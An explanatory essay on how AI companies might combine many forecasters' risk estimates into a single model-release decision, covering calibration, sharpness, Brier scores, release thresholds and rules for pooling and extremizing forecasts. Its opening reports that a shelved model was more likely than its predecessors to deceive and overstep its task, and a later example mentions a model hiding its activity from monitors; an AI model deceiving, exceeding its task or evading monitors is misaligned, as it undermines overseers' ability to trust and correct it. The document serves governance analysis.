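# Sharp or cautious forecasters: turning many AI risk judgments into one release decision

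## From many judgments to one release decision

Before an AI company releases a new frontier model, one near the limit of what AI systems can do, many people judge how much harm it could cause. Staff and outside organisations test it, and forecasters may estimate the risk as a number. These people often disagree, sometimes by a factor of a hundred. A committee or an executive must still decide whether to release the model, and therefore whose judgment to rely on.

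In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision. Researchers who tested the model inside the company had raised concerns about it, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more likely than its predecessors to deceive and to overstep its task, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

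Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had made a different decision about an earlier model, Astra. In *Path to Astra*, the company judged that the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI rates this level of cyber ability "Critical", and it made stronger safeguards a condition of release. So even after a model is found to be dangerous, someone still has to choose between refusing release and allowing it with conditions.

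The companies have written down who makes this decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Outside organisations have also worked inside OpenAI since November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which study or test AI models, would evaluate the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring.

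Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the work more finely. Staff experts assess the risks and draft a report, and separate internal reviewers look for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. Everything then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, and together they make "the ultimate determination". If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

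These procedures settle who drafts, who comments and who signs, but not how much each comment should count. Better tests would help but wouldn't remove the problem. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that ruling out one dangerous level of ability now requires assessments that are more subjective than it would like. Changing the decision-maker wouldn't remove the problem either. Jackson thinks OpenAI's refusal was probably right but objects to a private company making such decisions at all. A regulator in OpenAI's place would face the same conflicting judgments.

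### Grading a forecast

For a release decision, a forecast is a probability attached to an event that someone can later check. "This model is dangerous" doesn't qualify. "There is a 2% chance that this model plays a substantial part in an attack that kills a hundred people within a year of release" comes close, but someone would still have to define "a substantial part".

The base rate is how often events of that kind happen overall. Suppose that companies release a thousand comparable models and twenty of them go on to cause serious harm. The base rate is then 2%. (The thousand models are invented. Nobody has a record like that for frontier AI, which will matter a good deal.)

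A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, if a calibrated forecaster gives each of many models a 10% chance of causing serious harm, about one in ten will cause it. A single case can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because a model given a 10% chance may cause harm even if that probability was right.

Sharpness is how far a forecaster's probabilities lie from the middle or from the base rate, whether or not they are right. Suppose a hedged forecaster gives each of the thousand models a 2% chance of causing harm. A decisive forecaster gives 0.2% to 950 of them, two of which cause harm, and 36% to the other 50, 18 of which cause harm. Both forecasters are almost exactly calibrated, but only the decisive one helps a committee identify which models to worry about.

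The standard account of how calibration and sharpness fit together is *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007). Its rule is "the sharper the better, subject to calibration". The paper is about quantities such as wind speed, where a sharp forecast has a narrow spread, but the idea also applies to yes-or-no events. Gneiting and his colleagues point out that calibration depends on both the forecasts and what then happens. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can be sharp by flipping a coin and announcing 0% or 100%.

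They called someone who always repeats the long-run pattern a climatological forecaster. In a simulation of 10,000 predictions, a common calibration check could not distinguish this forecaster, or two others with built-in biases, from an ideal one who used all the available information.

Forecasters most often use the Brier score to combine calibration and sharpness into one number. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if no harm follows and 0.81 if harm does. For the thousand models, the hedged forecaster's average is 0.0196 and the decisive forecaster's is about 0.0135.

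Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His worked example has ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts score 0.19, while forecasting 30% every time would score 0.42. Brier counted the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2. On the 0-to-1 scale now in common use, these scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

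What bothered Brier was that forecasters learn to play whatever system grades them. He called this "hedging": saying something other than what one believes because it will score better. His score takes away the reason to do it. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of harm is q and reports r. The score they should expect is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise, so shading the report up or down makes the expected score worse. A grading method with this property is called a proper scoring rule. A hedged forecaster, whose probabilities stay close to one half or to the base rate, may still be reporting honestly, because they may not know enough to justify a probability further away.

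Brier's work offers support for both sharp and cautious forecasting. He thought the most useful forecasts were generally those with probabilities near 0 or 1. But he also wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". He supported this with a series of 85 forecasts, in which it rained on only about half of the occasions when the stated chance of rain was 80% or more.

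### The release threshold

To decide whether to release a model, the committee needs to know the probability p that it would cause serious harm if released, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let L be the loss if the company releases the model and it causes serious harm. Let C be the loss if the company holds back a model that would have been safe, and everyone goes without its benefits.

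Releasing the model has an expected cost of pL, since the loss comes only if harm occurs. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, since the refusal is a mistake only if the model was safe. Release is the better choice when

pL < (1 − p)C

and moving the terms in p to one side gives

p < C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the release threshold. If a wrong release is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, then C = 1, L = 99, and the threshold is 1/100, or 1%.

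If the probability p that the model is unsafe is 0.2%, releasing it has an expected loss of 0.198 and refusing has an expected loss of 0.998, so releasing is better. At 2%, the expected losses are 1.98 and 0.98, so refusing is better even though the model is 98% likely to be safe. At 20%, they are 19.8 and 0.8, and refusing is clearly better. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where a bank may rationally decline a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

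The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both doesn't change it. If a wrong release is 9 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold rises to 10%; if it is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Elkan warns that it's easy to measure a forgone benefit from one starting point and a damage from another, and so end up with contradictory costs. This applies with some force to AI companies, for whom a delayed product is a very visible loss. Here L has to mean how much worse things are after releasing a dangerous model than if the company had held it back, and C how much worse they are after holding back a safe model than if the company had released it.

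This reasoning isn't specific to AI. Weather forecasters use a closely related cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to Ångström in 1922. A road authority can pay C to protect a road against ice, or leave it unprotected and lose L if ice forms. It pays for protection whether or not ice forms, so its threshold for protecting the road is a probability of ice of C/L. With costs of 1 and 99, the threshold is 1.01%, which is practically the same as 1%.

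*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two probability thresholds for a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test first in between. An AI company can also test for longer, or release a model with restrictions, as OpenAI proposed for Astra. The 1% line is therefore a simplification for the point when testing has stopped and the answer must be yes or no.

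The release threshold is a probability of harm, so it also differs from the "capability thresholds" in company policies. Those are levels of ability, at hacking for example, and crossing one triggers further requirements.

### Three things people call caution

Everyone involved in a release decision wants to be careful, and the word covers at least three different habits.

A forecaster can be cautious by keeping their probability near the middle or the base rate, out of modesty about what they know. They can also shade the probability of harm upward because they think it is better to warn too often than too seldom. An institution can be cautious by setting a low threshold, which requires only an honest probability from the forecaster. *Meteorology 5540*, the University of Utah's lecture notes for student forecasters, divides the work this way, with the client working out the ratio of cost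 to loss and the forecaster supplying accurate probabilities.

These habits can lead to opposite decisions. A forecaster whose evidence suggests a 0.2% chance of serious harm might report the 2% base rate instead, because the evidence could be misleading. With a 1% threshold, that report stops the release, whereas 0.2% would have allowed it. A colleague whose evidence about another model suggests 20% might also report 2% for the same reason. If the committee heard only this colleague, it would still refuse the release, but it could not tell whether the case was marginal or alarming.

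With more forecasters, the loss can reverse the decision. Suppose two others put the second model at 0.2% and the committee averages the three numbers. If the colleague says 20%, the average is 6.8% and the company holds the model back. If the colleague says 2%, the average is 0.8% and the company releases it. The same modesty that blocked a release in one case has permitted one in the other, whereas if the colleague had shaded upward from 20%, the company would still have held the model back.

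Whether a modest forecaster's estimate rises or falls depends on what they move it toward. Moving toward one half raises both 0.2% and 20%, so it looks just like shading, while moving toward the base rate raises the 0.2% and lowers the 20%. A manager who praises staff for "being conservative" could be encouraging either.

Shading forecasts upward and setting a low threshold both make refusal more likely, and their effects compound. Suppose a forecaster multiplies every small probability of harm by ten to be safe, and the committee has already set its threshold at 1% to guard against a wrong release. The committee will then refuse any model whose risk the forecaster really puts at 0.1% or more. A 0.1% threshold is right for someone who thinks a wrong release is 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal, but neither the forecaster nor the committee chose that ratio.

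The Brier score is little help in spotting any of this. If a model turns out to be harmless, a forecast of 0.2% scores 0.000004 and a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004, both close to the perfect score of 0. A committee could grade its forecasters on harmless models for years and hardly notice the gap, even though the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the line.

People disagree about which forecaster an institution should promote and believe, and which should get more weight when a pooling rule, a formula that turns several people's probabilities into one, combines their answers. Those who would reward sharpness argue that a committee can act only on forecasts that separate the dangerous models from the safe ones. Those who would reward caution reply that confidently calling a dangerous model safe is the worst mistake, and many of them want a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence,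 before anyone approves a release. Decision analysts would keep caution out of the forecast and put all of it into the release threshold. Statisticians, following Gneiting and his colleagues, would ask for calibration first and prefer the sharper forecaster only among those who are well calibrated.

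## The case for rewarding sharp forecasters

People who would reward sharpness point out that calibration proves little. A forecaster who gives every model the base rate is calibrated, yet the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, called such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows that rate. Calibration doesn't even require knowing the base rate. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recall a 1998 theorem that someone who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibrated rain forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does, by following a mechanical procedure. A company that promoted people for calibration alone might end up with forecasters who can't tell one model from another.

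Gneiting and colleagues made this point with the simulation in which the ideal forecaster and three others looked the same on a calibration check. Each day, the simulation draws a number from a bell curve centred on zero, then draws the day's outcome from a second bell curve centred on that number. The ideal forecaster sees the first number and forecasts the second curve exactly. The climatological forecaster ignores the number and so has to use a wider curve. The "unfocused" forecaster sees the number but blends the right curve with one shifted up or down at random. The fourth, an idea of the meteorologist Hamill, randomly assigns each day's forecast to one of three students. One student forecasts too high, one too low, and one with too wide a spread.

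The calibration check measures where each outcome fell within that day's forecast distribution. A tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of their forecast distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on. Hamill's forecaster passes this check even though every student's forecast is wrong.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% range | Average width of that range | Score (lower is better) |
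|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

Unlike the second column, the third shows which forecaster is best. The last column, a version of the Brier score for quantities, gives the same result as the third. Gneiting and colleagues summed up their conclusions in one recommendation, to measure sharpness, especially when ranking forecasters.

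Wallis, in *Evaluating density forecasts*, objected that the simulation is unrealistic. In a more realistic example, existing statistical methods did distinguish between the competing forecasts, so Wallis saw no need for sharpness as an extra criterion. This objection concerns which tests to run and gives no reason to prefer a vaguer forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues also used real data, 5,136 forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the north-western United States. The sharpest of three methods had the best score in all seven months, even though its 90% ranges were slightly too narrow and contained 88.4% of outcomes.

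### What a good score is made of

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Put all the models to which a forecaster gave the same probability into one group. For group k, let p_k be the stated probability, f_k the share of models that turned out harmful, and w_k the group's share of all the models. Let b be the base rate. Then

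Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = sum over groups of w_k (f_k − p_k)²

resolution = sum over groups of w_k (f_k − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so despite its name, a higher number is worse. It is zero when every stated probability matches the observed frequency. Resolution measures how well the forecaster's groups separate harmful models from safe ones, and higher resolution improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster. With 20 harmful models in 1,000, it is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.

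The formula has no term for sharpness. The coin-flipper who announces 0% or 100% is sharp but has almost no resolution, because the events given 0% happen about as often as those given 100%. For a calibrated forecaster, however, f_k equals p_k, so resolution becomes a measure of sharpness: the average squared distance of the forecasts from the base rate. This is why the rule of Gneiting and colleagues needs the condition "subject to calibration".

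The split also distinguishes two kinds of hedging. Foster and Hart imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before wet days and 0% before dry ones, and scores a perfect 0. Another says 50% every day and scores 0.25, despite being calibrated. Someone could also hedge by saying 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones, which scores 0.0625. Anyone who notices the pattern can correct this hedging by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. Nobody can correct a constant 50% this way, because it comes before both wet and dry days.

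### A thousand models and a 1% threshold

Consider again the thousand invented models, 20 of which are harmful. Suppose the committee with the 1% threshold, which loses 99 for a wrong release and 1 for a wrong refusal, relies on one of three forecasters.

The hedged forecaster says 2% for every model, so the committee refuses them all, including 980 safe ones, for a loss of 980. That is the right decision given what the committee knows, because releasing every model would bring a loss of 20 × 99 = 1,980.

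The sharp, calibrated forecaster gives 900 models a 0.2% chance of being harmful and the other 100 an 18.2% chance. The committee releases the 900, of which 1.8 on average are harmful, and loses 178.2. It refuses the 100, of which 81.8 on average are safe, and loses 81.8, for a total loss of 260.

The falsely sharp forecaster says 0.1% for 950 models whose true rate is 1.5%. Suppose this forecaster correctly says 11.5% for the remaining 50. The committee releases the 950, of which 14.25 are harmful, and loses about 1,411. It loses another 44 by refusing the 50, for a total of 1,455.

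| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Cost to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 2% for all 1,000 | 0.0196 | 980 |
| Sharp and calibrated | 0.2% for 900, 18.2% for 100 | 0.0167 | 260 |
| Falsely sharp | 0.1% for 950, 11.5% for 50 | 0.0193 | 1,455 |

True sharpness is worth the most here, as it removes nearly three-quarters of the loss from hedging. False sharpness is much worse than hedging. The falsely sharp forecaster is right that the 950 models are safer than average, but greatly overstates how safe they are. Being stricter wouldn't necessarily protect the committee. If it lowered its threshold to 0.15%, it would refuse every model rated by the honest sharp forecaster and still release the falsely sharp forecaster's 950.

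Using Brier scores to reward sharpness is a problem because the falsely sharp forecaster scores slightly better than the hedged one. The gain from resolution (0.000475) is larger than the penalty for miscalibration (0.000186). A company that paid bonuses by Brier score would therefore pay more to the forecaster who did more damage. The score penalizes a gap of 1.4 percentage points equally wherever it falls, but for this committee the gap between 0.1% and 1.5% crosses the release threshold.

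*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) suggests a way around this. Any decision with known losses supplies a proper scoring rule, which grades forecasters by the loss from acting on their forecasts. Murphy's split still works under such a rule, and the penalty for miscalibration becomes the committee's regret, the extra loss from acting on the forecasts without correcting them. The falsely sharp forecaster's loss of 1,455 splits into 475 of regret and 980 that would remain after correction. Foster and Hart also proved that when forecasts are calibrated, this regret is zero for every decision-maker, whatever their losses. But the maximum regret from a given miscalibration grows with the stakes, so a penalty that looks tiny on the Brier scale may be large for a committee worried about a catastrophe.

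### Better whatever the costs

A committee doesn't always need to know whether a wrong release is 99 or 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal. DeGroot and Fienberg compared calibrated forecasters by their "refinement". Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who saw only A's forecasts could imitate B's by adding random noise.

For example, we can blur the sharp, calibrated forecaster's forecasts by tossing a coin for each of the 900 low-risk models. A model stays at 0.2% on heads and joins the group of 100 risky models on tails. On average, this leaves 450 models at 0.2% and 550 with a shared forecast of about 3.5%. The blurred forecasts are still calibrated, but acting on them raises the committee's loss from 260 to 620.

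No decision-maker can gain from this kind of blurring. Anyone who has A's forecasts could toss the coins themselves and then do whatever they would have done with B's, so having A's forecasts can't leave them worse off. The costs show the same thing. A committee that knows the true probability p for a group of models, and acts sensibly on it, has an expected cost per model of

the smaller of pL and (1 − p)C

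As p increases from zero, this expected loss rises linearly until p reaches the release threshold, then falls linearly. For any L and C, spreading forecasts out around the same average can therefore lower the average expected loss but can't raise it. With a threshold of 1%, a forecaster who always says 2% is close to the peak.

DeGroot and Fienberg connected refinement to David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s on when one experiment is more informative than another. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the idea to events with more than two possible outcomes. A forecaster who is better informed in this sense has at least as much resolution as a less informed one, whichever strictly proper scoring rule is used.

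Many pairs of calibrated forecasters can't be ranked this way, although the one who is always right is the most refined and the one who always repeats the base rate is the least. Foster and Hart give an example with ten events, five of which happen. One forecaster says 20% five times and 80% five times. The other says 0% twice, 100% twice and 50% six times. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but the first scores slightly better under another proper scoring rule.

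If the ten events are ten models causing harm, the better forecaster to follow depends on how bad each kind of mistake is for the committee. When releasing a harmful model is as bad as refusing a safe one, following the first forecaster leads to two mistakes and following the second leads to three. With a 1% threshold, a committee that follows the first forecaster refuses all ten models, including five safe ones. If it follows the second, it wrongly refuses only three, because it can safely release the two models at 0%.

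With a low threshold, some kinds of sharpness are therefore much more valuable than others. Suppose a fourth forecaster looks at the thousand models and correctly picks out ten that are certain to cause harm. The other 990 contain ten more harmful models, so this forecaster says 1.01% for each of them. The Brier score is 0.0099, by far the best of the four. But 1.01% is above the threshold, so the committee refuses everything, at a cost of 980, the same as with the hedged forecaster. If the forecaster spotted an eleventh harmful model, the committee would release the rest, and the cost would fall only to 891. This committee saves money when a forecaster can find the models that are safe enough to release, but the Brier score gives more credit for finding the ones that are certain to cause harm. *Predictability and economic value* concludes more generally, for weather forecasts, that a single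 score can't serve users with different costs.

### Must calibration come first?

The main objection is that none of this is useful until someone knows that the forecaster is calibrated. Machete (2011), in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*, attributes to Murphy and Wilks the view that forecasts need to be calibrated before anyone worries about their sharpness. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, call calibration the most fundamental aspect of a probabilistic forecaster's skill. Refinement, too, ranks only calibrated forecasters. Bröcker notes that when forecasters are not calibrated, the better informed of two may get the worse score if their miscalibration outweighs their advantage in information.

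Asking forecasters whether they are well calibrated doesn't reveal which ones are falsely sharp. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must expect to be well calibrated. A falsely sharp forecaster could therefore sincerely promise the committee that events given a 0.1% chance will happen about 0.1% of the time.

A forecaster who feigns certainty can also pass a calibration check. Machete describes a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a forecaster picks a random tenth of that range each time and announces that the outcome will certainly fall there. This forecaster is wrong nine times out of ten, but averaged over many rounds, the announcements match the long-run spread of outcomes. The forecaster therefore passes one of the three kinds of calibration that Gneiting and colleagues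 defined, while looking far sharper than the ideal forecaster. They had warned that none of the three was sufficient alone.

Forecast verifiers can answer part of this objection well. A proper score grades calibration and sharpness together, so nobody has to certify calibration before considering sharpness. Their rule also doesn't require forecasters to overstate their confidence. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) restates the aim as the sharpest calibrated forecast that the available information allows. For someone with no information about a particular model, that forecast is the base rate.

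They also argue that miscalibration is the easier fault to fix. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasting, explain that statistical correction can always improve reliability in principle but can't add resolution. If it rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, the user can read 70% as 40%. This doesn't help with a forecaster who says the same thing every day. Foster and Hart showed that the user can make the correction as the forecasts come in. Each time the forecaster says 70%, the user looks up how often it rained on earlier days with that forecast and uses that frequency instead. In the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the original penalty for miscalibration, even if an adversary chooses the weather. On this view, a company should look for people who can separate dangerous models from safe ones, and then correct their numbers itself.

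The reply works less well for the falsely sharp forecaster. Correcting the 0.1% forecasts to 1.5% makes the committee refuse those 950 models, so the loss falls from 1,455 to 980, the same as with the hedged forecaster. It falls no further because the forecaster never found a group of models with a true risk below 1%.

The correction also needs a record of outcomes, and the committee loses 99 for each harmful release in that record. If the true rate is 1.5%, there is about a 22% chance that the first hundred releases are all harmless and the record shows no problem with the forecaster. Rain forecasters get a new outcome every day, but it is far from clear that anyone can build a comparable record for AI risk.

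If a decisive forecaster has no track record, the committee must decide whether to follow them without knowing if they are truly sharp. Suppose it must either follow the forecaster on all thousand models or refuse everything. Following leads to a loss of 260 if the forecaster is truly sharp and 1,455 if falsely sharp, while refusing everything leads to a loss of 980. Following is therefore better if the chance of true sharpness is above about 40%. If a forecaster who isn't truly sharp would instead know nothing and have picked the 950 models at random, the loss from following them would be 1,930, and the committee would need to be at least 57% confident that the forecaster is truly sharp. The committee needs evidence of calibration beyond the forecaster's decisiveness, but it doesn't need to be certain.

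## Pooling forecasts and making the result more extreme

A committee that can't tell whether one forecaster is truly sharp will usually ask several. Suppose ten people judge the same model. Nine put the chance of serious harm at 0.1%, and the tenth puts it at 10%. The committee still has its 1% threshold and needs one number to compare with it. Four simple pooling rules give four different numbers:

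| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Decision at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 1.09% | Refuse |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.16% | Release |
| Median | 0.1% | Release |
| Maximum | 10% | Refuse |

The choice of rule decides the release, even though all four rules use the same ten forecasts.

Only the geometric mean needs explaining. It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. The rule multiplies the ten odds together and takes the tenth root. The arithmetic is easier with log odds, because multiplying odds then becomes adding:

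log odds of p = ln(p / (1 − p))

pooled log odds = the average of the panel's log odds

On this scale, 0.1% is −6.91 and 10% is −2.20. The average of nine forecasts at −6.91 and one at −2.20 is −6.44, which converts back to 0.16%.

The rules differ in how much one person can do. Under the mean, the tenth panelist only just stops the release. If they had said 9%, the mean would have been 0.99% and the committee would have gone ahead. Under the geometric mean, they could stop it only by giving odds of about eleven million to one that the model will cause harm. Under the median, nothing they say matters. Under the maximum they have a veto, but so does everyone else, so a larger panel will tend to refuse more models whatever the models are like. (A yes-or-no vote would come out nine to one for release and lose the 10% altogether.)

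The geometric mean gives a confidently reassuring forecaster much more influence than the mean does. Suppose a committee releases a model only if the pooled risk is below 1%, and nine people say 2% while one says one in a million. Nine of the ten would refuse the release, and the mean is 1.8%, but the geometric mean is 0.75%, so the committee releases the model. If anyone says exactly 0%, the geometric mean is zero. Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, note that analysts typically replace 0% with something like 1%, and say they know of no principled way to choose the replacement. With a 1% threshold, that choice alone could determine whether the committee releases the model.

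### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the mean is the correct probability. Under the same assumption for the panel of ten, harm will follow in 1.09% of cases.

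This matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a committee finds two experts equally credible, and one puts the chance of disaster at 10%. If the other says 0.1%, the mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1.04%. If the other says one in a billion, the mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean falls to about 0.001%. A committee that uses the geometric mean would then release the model, even though one of the two experts puts the chance of disaster at 10%.

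Defenders of the geometric mean reply that well-calibrated forecasters say "one in a billion" only when they have overwhelming evidence, so they should count for more, just as a person who has seen how a coin landed should outweigh one who hasn't. This is a good reply when the forecasters are in fact well calibrated. But people also get such numbers by running a calculation and reporting the output, without allowing for the chance that the calculation rests on a mistake. A committee without a track record for its forecasters can't easily tell these cases apart.

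One advantage of the geometric mean over the mean is that the panel responds to new evidence as one consistent person would, reaching the same result whether it updates before or after pooling. Suppose the ten panelists all see a new test result and agree that it multiplies the odds of harm by ten. If they update first and the committee then takes the mean, it gets 6.2%. If the committee takes the mean first and then updates, it gets 9.9%. With the geometric mean, it gets 1.6% either way.

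The mean of the log odds also does better on ordinary forecasting questions. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla compared pooling rules on 899 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight. The mean of the probabilities had a Brier score of 0.122, the median 0.121 and the mean of the log odds 0.116. But these scores cover all sorts of questions, so they are weak evidence about which rule is safer when one forecaster in ten warns of a catastrophe.

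The dispute has already affected estimates of AI risk. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates used a geometric mean over many simulated forecasts to put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence at about 1.6%. The essay argues that arithmetic means mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The second claim could well be true without supporting the 1.6% estimate. If 90 of 100 possible worlds have a risk of 0.1% and the other 10 have a risk of 10%, most worlds are quite safe, but the average risk is 1.09%. The expected loss from a release depends on that average.

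The right rule depends on why the forecasters disagree. The mean suits a panel whose members made incompatible assumptions, only one of which can be true. The geometric mean is better when everyone is estimating the same thing from a similar starting point and their errors scatter in both directions. The median protects against a blunder or a typing error. The maximum makes sense if the most worried person knows something the others don't.

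### Why a pooled forecast may be too timid

All four rules give an answer between the panel's lowest and highest forecasts. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) uses a small example to show why the right answer can lie outside that range. A basket holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Someone draws a coin and flips it, and it comes up heads. Anyone who sees the flip should think there is a 2/3 chance that it's the two-headed coin. If two people each report 2/3 after seeing the same flip, the pooled answer should be 2/3. If they saw different flips of the same coin, it should be 4/5, because two heads are stronger evidence than one.

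The committee hears "2/3" twice in both cases, and nothing in the forecasts reveals which case it is in.

Extremizing is a way to get from 2/3 to 4/5. It pushes a pooled probability further from a reference point, usually one half, than the pooling rule put it. In its most common form, it multiplies the pooled log odds by a factor a:

extremized log odds = a × pooled log odds

Multiplying the log odds by a factor a is the same as raising the odds to the power a. A factor of 1 changes nothing. For the two coin-watchers, the pooled odds are 2 to 1, so a factor of 2 gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5.

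In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explained why making pooled forecasts more extreme might work. One reason is that when the right answer is near 0% or 100%, forecasts have little room to err toward that limit. Suppose the right answer is 1%, and two people get the odds wrong by a factor of ten in opposite directions. They say 0.1% and 9.2%, and the mean is 4.6%. The high forecast misses by much more than the low one, which can't go below zero, so random error pulls the mean toward 50%. It doesn't do this to the median or, arguably, to the mean of the log odds. In this example, averaging the log odds gives exactly 1%.

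The other reason is that each person has only part of the information. Someone who knows they are missing a lot should give a cautious forecast, and averaging ten cautious forecasts produces another cautious one, even if the ten people together know enough to be nearly certain. This affects the mean, the median and the mean of the log odds. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar add that an average of forecasts is underconfident even when every forecaster is calibrated.

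How far to push depends on how much of the panel's information is shared. If n people start from the same base rate and then each see separate evidence, their evidence adds up on the log-odds scale:

combined log odds = log odds of the base rate + the sum of each person's move away from it

That amounts to extremizing the geometric mean by a factor of n, with the base rate as the reference point. The evidence has to be independent once we know whether the event happens, as two flips of the same coin are. If everyone has seen the same evidence, the right factor is 1.

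Real panels are somewhere in between. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) fitted the factor to more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. The best values were between about 1.2 and 3.9, and the method beat several widely used pooling rules. The factor should have been in the hundreds or more if the experts' evidence had been fully independent, so they apparently knew mostly the same things.

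Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar later built a model of such overlaps. In the model, all information about an event is a pool of tiny pieces, some pointing toward the event and some against it. The event happens if the positive pieces outweigh the negative ones. Each forecaster sees the total for one part of the pool and gives an honest probability based on it. The best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' parts overlap. They called earlier extremizing "ad hoc" and warned that a factor fitted to past questions may partly reflect chance features of those questions.

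### A factor chosen without hindsight

A theoretical factor would avoid that problem, and Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) derived one in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*. In their setup, someone picks a pooling rule, and then an adversary chooses what each expert knows to make the rule do as badly as possible. No rule can guarantee anything useful if the adversary is unrestricted, so they assumed, roughly, that each extra expert adds less when the committee has already heard from more of the others.

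A pooled forecast can be judged by how much of the possible improvement over the prior it achieves. The prior is the forecast someone would make without any expert's evidence, and the possible improvement is how much better someone who knew everything that all the experts knew would do. With seven experts, trusting one at random guarantees about 14% of that improvement, averaging guarantees 25%, and averaging and then extremizing guarantees 31%. The recommended extremizing factor depends on the number of experts and approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73, for large panels.

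These guarantees have two limits. Neyman and Roughgarden studied forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, and Sevilla applied their result to log odds. Neyman and Roughgarden also proved that no fixed factor can be best both when experts have identical information and when their information is independent. Neyman told Sevilla that people should ultimately choose the factor from data. One of the paper's authors, commenting on Sevilla's post, also suspected that extremizing makes less sense when forecasts vary less, because similar forecasts suggest shared information.

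The assumption of diminishing returns can fail too. Sevilla mentions a card game proposed by Ord in which players A, B and C each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each says that C has a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say this while holding the king, so C must have it and is certain to win. Yet any average of the two forecasts is 50%, and extremizing away from one half leaves it unchanged. Similarly, if one tester finds that an AI model can break into a network and another finds that it can hide its activity from monitors, neither may be very worried until they share their findings.

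### What the forecasting tournaments showed

Much of the evidence for extremizing comes from geopolitical forecasting. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports that in 2010 the US government funded a tournament to find the best ways of collecting and combining probability judgments. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

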